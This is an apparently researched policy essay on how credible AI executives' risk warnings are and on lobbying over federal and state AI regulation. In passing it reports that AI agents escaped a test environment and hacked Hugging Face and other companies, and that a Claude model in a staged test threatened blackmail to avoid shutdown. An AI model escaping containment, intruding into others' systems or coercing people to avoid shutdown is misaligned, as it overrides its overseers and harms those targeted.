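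In 1966, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could become persuasive by arguing against his own interests. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, but persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. His bad character helped him in the first case because he could have had no selfish reason to want stronger law enforcement.

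Later experiments found related effects. In three studies, participants trusted a political candidate who praised an opponent more than one who attacked an opponent. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that researchers can gain trust by criticising their own earlier work and promising to reform it.

Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, studied how carefully people check what a speaker says. They showed 507 German-speaking participants a table of results on chocolate milk and memory, along with a man's incorrect interpretation of it. He was presented as a university scientist, a health insurance spokesman or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer, and he argued either for or against the drink. About 54% of participants read the table correctly when the lobbyist defended the product, compared with about 33% when he argued against it. The side he took made no significant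 difference when he was presented as the scientist or the spokesman.

The lobbyist groups had only 107 people, and the researchers had to exclude the 42% of all participants who couldn't remember who had been speaking. That 42% may matter more than the main result, because many people who hear an executive's warning on the radio will forget who gave it. Even so, the experiment shows that arguments against the speaker's own interest can be dangerous, because people relax and check less carefully when a lobbyist seems to be conceding something.

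### Is a warning an admission or an advertisement?

On this evidence, an AI executive who says "our product is safe" should persuade few sceptics and invite close checking. One who says "our product could be dangerous" should persuade more sceptics and invite less checking, provided that listeners think the warning goes against the company's interests. If they think it helps to sell the product, the advantage should disappear. Unlike a similar warning about a car, a warning that AI may be too powerful to control might appeal to potential investors.

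How much a warning should persuade a listener depends on how often the executive would give it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous, and that an executive would issue a warning in 60% of cases where the product is dangerous and 10% of cases where it is safe, because false alarms scare away customers. After hearing a warning, the listener should raise the estimate to 60%. If warnings also attracted investors, so that the executive would give one in 50% of the safe cases, the listener should raise the estimate only to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two sensible people can draw different conclusions from the same speech.

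In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account worked much better with both groups, and most participants had never heard of the incident.

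The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Engagious gives no sample sizes and rewrote other parts of the script between the two rounds. The subject may also have been more of a problem than the speakers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that the danger of AI destroying humanity was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best.

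Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* argues against the view that talk of doom is advertising. If such talk sold products, the heads of the largest technology companies would use it most, yet most of them dismissed the idea and Musk was the only exception. This is good evidence that the talk doesn't help every company, but weaker evidence about start-ups that need to raise billions of dollars, since they are selling a future technology to investors, while Microsoft mostly sells office software to companies that want predictability. The warnings may also have a downside that the speakers did not foresee. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that founders who told people for years that AI could replace them now seem baffled that people believed it.

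Some observations would help to separate the two readings:

- **Sacrifice.** An executive who delays a release, or backs a rule that binds the company harder than its rivals, is paying for the warning. One who asks for rules that the company already meets is paying very little.
- **Detail.** An advertisement would stick to the awesome power of future systems. An admission would describe a fault in a product on sale today, preferably before a journalist finds it.
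- **Consistency.** If the company believes the warning, its lobbyists should be asking for matching rules in private, and its investors should be hearing about the same danger.
- **Effect on buyers.** Researchers could randomly attribute one warning to a chief executive, an academic or nobody, then ask people both whether they want regulation and whether they want the product. A warning that raised demand for the product and did nothing for regulation would be working as an advertisement.

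Brodeur and colleagues ran something close to that last test. Bad news about AI's energy use raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points and lowered people's intention to use AI by 9.3 points. Bad news about AI can therefore reduce sales, at least among ordinary consumers. But high energy use doesn't make AI look impressive, so the result is weaker evidence about warnings that also flatter the product. None of these tests would settle whether an executive is sincere, because someone can fully believe a warning and still profit from it.

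### Sam Bankman-Fried and the crypto bill

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then 30, was the cryptocurrency industry's best-known face in Washington. He ran FTX, a Bahamas-based exchange for trading digital coins. Fortune put him on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett. That April he shared a conference stage with Bill Clinton and Tony Blair.

He promoted the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, introduced on 3 August 2022. It would have had the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulate trading in Bitcoin and similar coins. Most crypto companies preferred that agency to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had already brought many cases against the industry.

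Bankman-Fried had the access, money and credibility that a famous executive can offer. He had testified in February to the Senate committee that Stabenow chaired. FTX's head of policy was a former CFTC commissioner, and the agency's chairman later told senators that he and his staff had met the company's team ten times in 14 months. Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million openly in the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats, and said afterwards that he had given Republicans a similar amount in dark money. His message also had appeal because he owned a crypto exchange and seemed to be arguing against his own interest by asking the government to regulate such exchanges.

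Bankman-Fried's own industry was less impressed. In October a draft of the bill leaked, and people who write decentralised finance software, which lets users trade without a company in the middle, feared it would force them to register. He then published his own proposed standards for the industry, and critics accused him of designing rules to suit FTX.

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX itself had created. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, said that Binance would sell its holding of the token and that he would not support people who "lobby against other industry players behind their backs". Customers rushed to withdraw their money, which FTX did not have, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Within days the Vox journalist Kelsey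 Piper published messages in which Bankman-Fried agreed that his public support for regulation had been just PR.

Stabenow and Boozman argued that the collapse made their bill more necessary. This was a fair point, since customers had lost billions on an exchange that US regulators barely supervised. The committee held a hearing on 1 December but never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2023. By then, politicians who had welcomed Bankman-Fried's donations were trying to get rid of them. Prosecutors later said he had used customers' money to make more than $100 million in political donations. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

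The bill was already in trouble when FTX failed in November. It hadn't had a committee vote, little time remained, and part of the industry opposed it. After the collapse, no one could credibly argue that the industry's favourite bill had come from responsible people. The SEC sued Binance and Coinbase, the largest American exchange, in June 2023, though it might have done so even if FTX had survived. The House did not pass a broad bill on crypto markets until May 2024, by 279 votes to 136. By then the industry was putting its political money into Fairshake, a super PAC with no celebrity as its public face.

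AI companies have spread the risk more widely. They have several famous executives, who often disagree in public, and no bill depends on any one of them as the crypto bill came to depend on Bankman-Fried. Their largest election donors, such as Brockman, are mostly not their best-known speakers. Hundreds of millions of people also use the companies' products, so one person's disgrace would be unlikely to bring a company down in nine days. But as with crypto, much of what lawmakers know about the most advanced models comes from the people who sell them. If one of those people turned out to have lied about safety, lawmakers would have reason to doubt the others.

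## What have AI chief executives asked governments for?

Since 2023 the heads of the largest AI companies have asked governments for a licensing agency, light regulation, tighter chip controls and, this year, help in slowing down. They usually say their positions changed because the technology did. The technology has changed, but so have the president, the competition and the companies' finances, often within the same few months, so dates alone can't show why an executive's position changed. It is easier to see whom each proposed rule would have bound, which gives some idea of how much the executive was offering.

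### Sam Altman

Altman made the best-known request on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check that companies complied.

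Altman told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified with him, opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

Six days later, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a post on the company's website, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit the most advanced projects. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capability.

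When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he no longer asked for a licensing agency. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, asked how a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would affect America's chances in the AI race. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single light-touch federal framework, and he doubted that the government's standards institute needed to set AI standards. He had largely reversed himself, since licensing by an agency that can revoke the licence is a form of prior approval. But Cruz's question was leading, and licensing the largest developers is narrower than approving every release.

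Altman gave speed as his reason, telling the committee that America's lead over China was not large. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, apparently at much lower cost. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the next day Altman had joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. With spending planned on that scale, OpenAI had far more to lose from a delayed release than it had in 2023, and the new administration had no interest in a licensing agency.

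This year Altman moved part of the way back. In June, after Trump signed an order on government review of advanced models, Altman published his own detailed framework for regulating AI. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day he told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". His stated reason was that the company needed safety evidence strong enough that "people don't have a bunch of anxiety", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. In 2023 he had talked about the harm AI might do, but this answer was at least as much about public anxiety.

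Those nerves arose because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development, so Altman was asking for something popular. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Senator Kennedy, who had drawn the licensing plan out of Altman three years earlier, said that the AI labs cared about "three letters: I-P-O" as well as humanity (Nichols, 2026, *GOP's lost week*). A coming share sale could push an executive for or against a slowdown. Investors pay for growth, which a slowdown would threaten, but a company selling shares must also tell buyers in writing about serious risks, and another such hack would be hard to explain to them.

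### Dario Amodei

Amodei has asked for binding rules more consistently than Altman, but until this year the rules he proposed were modest. In July 2023 he told the same Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, require testing and auditing of powerful new models, and fund better ways of measuring what models can do.

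On 5 June 2025, after the House had passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article, *Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*. He argued that ten years was far too long because AI might change the world fundamentally within two. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would leave states unable to act and the country with no national policy.

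He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most powerful models would have to publish how they test for national security risks and what they do about those risks before release. He objected to preempting state laws before a federal rule existed, but accepted that such a standard could override them.

Amodei supported the case with an embarrassing fact about his own product. Anthropic's testers had staged a scenario in which a Claude model learned that an engineer was going to shut it down and threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. An executive who wanted only to advertise would probably have chosen a different story. But the rule would have required little change at Anthropic, because, as Amodei pointed out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies much like the ones he wanted Congress to require.

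In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers. He still wanted lawmakers to begin with transparency and to keep chips from China. He argued that stopping or substantially slowing AI was untenable, because the recipe for powerful models was simple enough that others would follow it, and authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones held back.

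By September he had become one of the most outspoken people calling for a slowdown, according to Rugaber and colleagues, who link the calls by several chief executives to incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that the labs wanted governments to slow the pace so that AI's abilities would not outstrip their capacity to control it. Anthropic had itself reported that its agents, like OpenAI's, hacked into other companies' systems.

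A leading company gains when everybody slows down, because its rivals stop catching up, but this doesn't explain Amodei's change of position well. He opposed a slowdown in January, when Anthropic was already among the leaders and newspapers had already reported that it was preparing to list its shares. The main changes since then were a run of accidents and the government's sudden interest in Anthropic's models, which had led to June's export controls. Calling for a slowdown was also politically risky, because Trump opposed it and Anthropic was still in court with the Pentagon. Chatbot subscribers are now suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, arguing that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors.

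Amodei's own objection from January remains unanswered. In late September the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, which is far less than an agreement to slow down. Within days, Trump said he did not want to cooperate too much.

### Musk, Hassabis, Pichai and Zuckerberg

Musk has long given the same reason for government action, that AI could endanger civilisation, though his own stake in the matter has changed completely. In 2017 he told American state governors that AI was a rare case in which regulation should come before the disaster. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risk. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

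Elon Musk incorporated xAI less than two weeks before the March 2023 open letter in which he called for a pause on its competitors' work. That September he told reporters after a private Senate forum that AI needed a referee. He spent the first months of 2025 working for an administration that had just revoked federal rules on AI, and in September 2026 he was again among those asking for more oversight. A pause in 2023 would have helped xAI catch up, but a slowdown in 2026 would also restrict xAI, which now runs one of the largest computing sites in the world.

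Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should treat AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He suggested starting with an international scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has Chinese members. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. By June he was supporting a coalition led by the United States.

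Sundar Pichai, Hassabis's superior at Google, wrote in the Financial Times in January 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate, and suggested Europe's data protection law as a foundation. He has never withdrawn the general claim, but by November 2025 his focus had shifted to which government should regulate AI. He complained on Fox News that state legislatures had more than a thousand AI bills before them, and asked for a national approach so that American companies could compete with China. Between the two statements, ChatGPT had launched and Google had gone from leading in AI to trying to catch up.

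Mark Zuckerberg has mostly asked governments to leave open AI models alone. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argued that releasing models for anyone to download would make AI safer and keep power from concentrating, and that governments would do well to support it. A year later, after starting a costly new laboratory to build superintelligence, he wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta's latest open models had also disappointed developers that spring, while Chinese companies were giving away strong ones, which made openness less useful to Meta as a business strategy. According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), he has kept Meta out of this year's calls for a slowdown.

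### The joint appeals of 2026

In May 2023 the rival executives Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had already signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement contained no specific requests, whereas the appeals of 2026 did, though those requests often concerned the conduct of others.

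At the start of June, Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote to Congress about biological weapons, according to QOSHE's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). Hassabis also signed. They asked for a law requiring companies that sell custom DNA and RNA to check each order for sequences that could make a dangerous pathogen. The rule is sensible, since AI could help an amateur design such a sequence but somebody still has to manufacture it. But the sellers would bear the whole cost, even though AI developers' models had made the check more urgent.

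On 17 June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took a larger proposal to heads of government at a closed lunch on the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, France. The details come from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC and from OpenAI's own briefing, both covered in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Amodei asked the leaders to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, meaning controls on who may use the strongest systems, and on trade in chips and critical components. He wanted China left out. He also asked for joint work on AI-assisted hacking, bioterrorism and intelligence.

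Altman made a milder-sounding request, for an international forum to establish accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of risks and give nations a place to cooperate. He had already called in the Washington Post in July 2024 for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries, so the June proposal was less of a departure for him than for Hassabis. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a lead in setting standards.

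The other governments had a reason to hesitate. Days earlier, the US government had made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its two strongest models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. European officials were already worried about an American "kill switch" over technology they depended on, and the executives were inviting them to join a group led by the country that had just cut off access. But for Anthropic, an agreed system of access among allies would have been much better than an order that arrived without warning. The proposal could have served both safety and Anthropic's sales.

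In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, made their own appeal, asking the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). The request would have bound their own employers.

The open letter of 27 August went back to asking things of everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations warned that the world had only months to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) sets out what they wanted:

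- Every organisation should fix its worst weaknesses and demand better security in whatever it buys or builds, including code written by AI.
- Technology and security companies should share intelligence and make AI-powered defences that hospitals and water plants can actually use.
- Governments should pay for cyber defence and coordinate it locally, nationally and internationally.
- Frontier developers should give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money, training and practical help.

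The last item is a duty on the AI companies themselves, but no signatory attached a commitment, deadline or sum of money to it. Fulfilling the duty would also introduce new customers to the companies' products.

Public Citizen answered with a statement titled *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. J.B. Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy, said the companies had released powerful systems and fought meaningful regulation, and were now crying for help with dangers they had created. He argued that if the threat justified urgent government action, it also justified binding rules, independent oversight and accountability for the companies responsible.

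None of the signatories seems to have replied to Public Citizen directly. Anthropic could have pointed out that it had asked for mandatory testing since 2023, and the banks and telecoms companies on the list had built none of the models in question. Branch's charge is strongest against the letter itself, because the signatories described the attacks as close and serious and asked governments for money and coordination, but did not ask for any rules on the developers. Altman had asked for at least three such rules in his 2023 testimony.

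### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump had already shown how much regulation he would accept. On 21 May he called off an Oval Office event with technology executives because he disliked the text of an order on reviewing frontier models, saying he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that the version he signed in June gave the government 30 days to examine a model before release, less time than some in the industry expected, and left participation voluntary. The executives who came to lunch in September asked for more regulation than that, though Trump had promised that morning never to stifle the technology.

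Seven people signed the accord: Trump, Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk. Brockman, rather than Altman, signed for OpenAI. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting, but Rugaber and colleagues do not list him as a signatory.

The Associated Press counts four voluntary steps in the accord. Each company would put "robust internal controls" in place for its AI systems. An independent external auditor would assess whether those controls worked, and a committee of the company's board would read the internal and external auditors' reports. The fourth appears to be a promise, quoted by The Straits Times, to work to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This was the only clause that named a specific failure,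 and both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently had such a failure.

Trump also said that the companies had agreed to win over people living near their data centres by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. He planned a committee of about ten people to monitor the whole effort and an official to oversee the agreement.

The accord sets no penalties for companies that break it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Trump expected the companies to police each other, because "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it could still face a consumer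 protection case for deception.

The design resembles the system that governs company accounts in the United States. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud. The act requires listed companies to maintain internal financial controls, larger ones to have an outside auditor check those controls, and independent directors to oversee the auditor. The accord copies these three layers, but it has no equivalent of the public board that inspects auditors or the prison penalties for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The AI companies will choose their own auditors, and no regulator has yet decided what an AI audit must cover. After the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, it will therefore be clear which companies have hired one, but not whether the auditor is any good.

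In July 2023 Biden's White House announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had voluntarily agreed to safeguards that involved some outside testing. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. In 2026 the executives promised some things that they had promised in 2023 or were already doing. The committee of directors is the main advance, since a director who has read a damning report can't later claim ignorance.

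Trump pulled Zuckerberg forward to explain the accord to reporters, and Zuckerberg presented it as a complete system of controls. Amodei, who had also signed it, said that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion. The previous evening he had met John Thune, the Senate majority leader, in Thune's office. Thune welcomed the accord as a step in the right direction and said that he was still looking for a way to "codify some safety protections", Nichols reports. Amodei evidently regarded the accord as a start and went on asking for legislation.

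That day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz, who had chaired Altman's hearing in 2025, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Separate talks between the parties on a safety bill had also stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the election. The Senate then left Washington for the campaign. The executives' voluntary promise was the only AI safety measure to come out of Washington that week, which suited the companies that wanted nothing more but not those asking for a law.

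## How have companies fought over state AI laws and a national standard?

While the heads of AI companies were asking Washington for oversight, state legislatures were already writing rules. Companies fought some of these laws, bargained over others, and several times endorsed a law once it had been softened enough. Meanwhile, much of the industry was asking Congress to override all of these state laws.

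### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

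OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI safety, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its offices, so moving would not exempt a company. He also noted that Kwon had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

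Anthropic instead negotiated over the bill, asking Wiener in July to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to bar the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before anything had gone wrong. Wiener largely agreed to both in August. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A year later Amodei was less enthusiastic, saying in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the company had "mixed feelings" because precise tests would soon have gone out of date.

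Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model in a riskier setting could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a second bill that drew on their report.

That bill, SB 53, kept the transparency requirements and dropped most of the others. Developers that pass the same computing threshold and have more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and explain what they tested before releasing a model. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and later bills copied those figures.

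OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to let federal and international safety agreements count as compliance with state law, but did not ask for another veto. The final law contains a limited version of this, which allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. European commitments don't count.

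Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Wiener was delighted, since most trade associations opposed the bill. The endorsement helped him and required little change from Anthropic, which already published much of what the law called for.

By then, legislators had also removed the bill's requirement for outside audits from 2030. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who could claim whistleblower protection. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so engineers elsewhere in the company, who are quite likely to be the ones who notice a problem, may have no protection under it.

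### New York and Connecticut

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman, and the state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Their version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that fines that large could hurt smaller companies that committed technical breaches. Bores answered that the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

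Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording close to California's. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an oversight office inside its financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, but the industry's largest super PAC later spent heavily against Bores when he ran for Congress.

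Connecticut's SB 5 covers much more than frontier models, including companion chatbots and automated hiring tools. The trade association CCIA opposed it at a hearing on 4 March 2026. On 7 May its state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reports. Lamont's resistance had helped to stop broad AI bills in Connecticut in 2024 and 2025, but he signed SB 5.

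The veto request failed, while OpenAI and Anthropic had partly succeeded in the larger states by asking for particular changes early enough for legislators to make them. CCIA asked a governor to block an entire bill that the governor's own party had just passed. A trade association has less room to ask for particular changes because it needs a position that all its members can accept, and opposing a bill outright is the easiest one to agree on.

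### OpenAI's plan to make the states match

OpenAI began by asking the White House in March 2025 for protection from state AI rules. Lehane suggested that companies could voluntarily let a federal institute review their models in return for liability protection, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). He argued that China would benefit if American companies had to obey burdensome state laws. Fortune (2025) noted that states then had 741 AI bills pending. The proposal favoured the developers, since they could stop volunteering without the states automatically regaining their powers.

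Congress did not take up the offer, and Lehane turned to the states. Under his new plan, which he calls "reverse federalism", large states adopt similar rules that together become a national standard in practice, without Congress passing a law. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes a state-by-state campaign that started with California and New York and moved on to Illinois. By July 2026, Lehane was presenting all three states as evidence that the country was settling on a common baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

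OpenAI wants states to share rules, and legislators have to consider which ones. In Illinois, it supported a bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Illinois eventually enacted a different frontier bill, SB 315. If several states had adopted the same shield, it would also have been a national standard, and much more valuable to OpenAI than a shared reporting form.

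Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) judged that OpenAI had successfully influenced the California and New York laws. That seems right about the direction, since New York's law ended up closer to California's and California adopted part of what Lehane had asked for. But OpenAI can't take all the credit. Hochul had her own reasons to prefer a text that another large state had already enacted, since it was less likely to scare off employers. OpenAI has since enlarged its state team. One recruit had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, which suggests that the plan extends beyond Democratic states.

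According to Forkast (2026), on 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills that were awaiting Newsom's signature. They covered independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety, and biological threats. Two years earlier the company had opposed SB 1047, which also called for outside audits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, opposing outside inspection would have looked foolish.

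The weakness of reverse federalism is that no company can make a state stop at the agreed baseline. A bill before the Massachusetts senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to check their models for catastrophic risks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic has split from other large technology companies over the bill. If it passes, Massachusetts will be the strictest state and will set the practical standard for everyone, in place of the one OpenAI chose.

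### The moratorium and what replaced it

The industry's most ambitious attempt to stop state regulation was the ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. With a few exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep it. Anthropic lobbied against it, and Amodei publicly argued for a federal transparency standard instead. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* contrasted Anthropic with other technology companies, most of which were trying to win the new administration's favour.

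The ban was in a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority but can only contain measures that concern money. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funding, so that a state could regulate AI if it gave up the money. This turned rural states that wanted both against the ban. Forty state attorneys general had already signed a letter opposing it, and 17 Republican governors followed with their own.

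Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on children and on artists' likenesses. She then abandoned it because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

The vote exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Cruz voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed, and its other supporters had nothing to gain from voting to keep it when it was bound to fail. But later opponents could cite the tally, and the vote made lawmakers wary of any plan that took power from the states without setting a federal rule. An attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed later that year.

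Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to form the task force that challenges state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some leftover federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that each law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. That process is slow, and the order didn't stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act within days.

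On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI or punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade association CCIA, praised the framework but warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". The job of writing a bill fell to Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

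### From a ceiling to a floor

The preemption clause in their June draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws it would override, including California's requirement that developers post summaries of their training data and part of a California law on labelling AI-made content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", a word the draft's sponsors did not distinguish from preemption. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal version.

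In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have faced an inspection every six months by licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in the state laws. So Congress would have taken over the states' rules and added audits and bigger fines.

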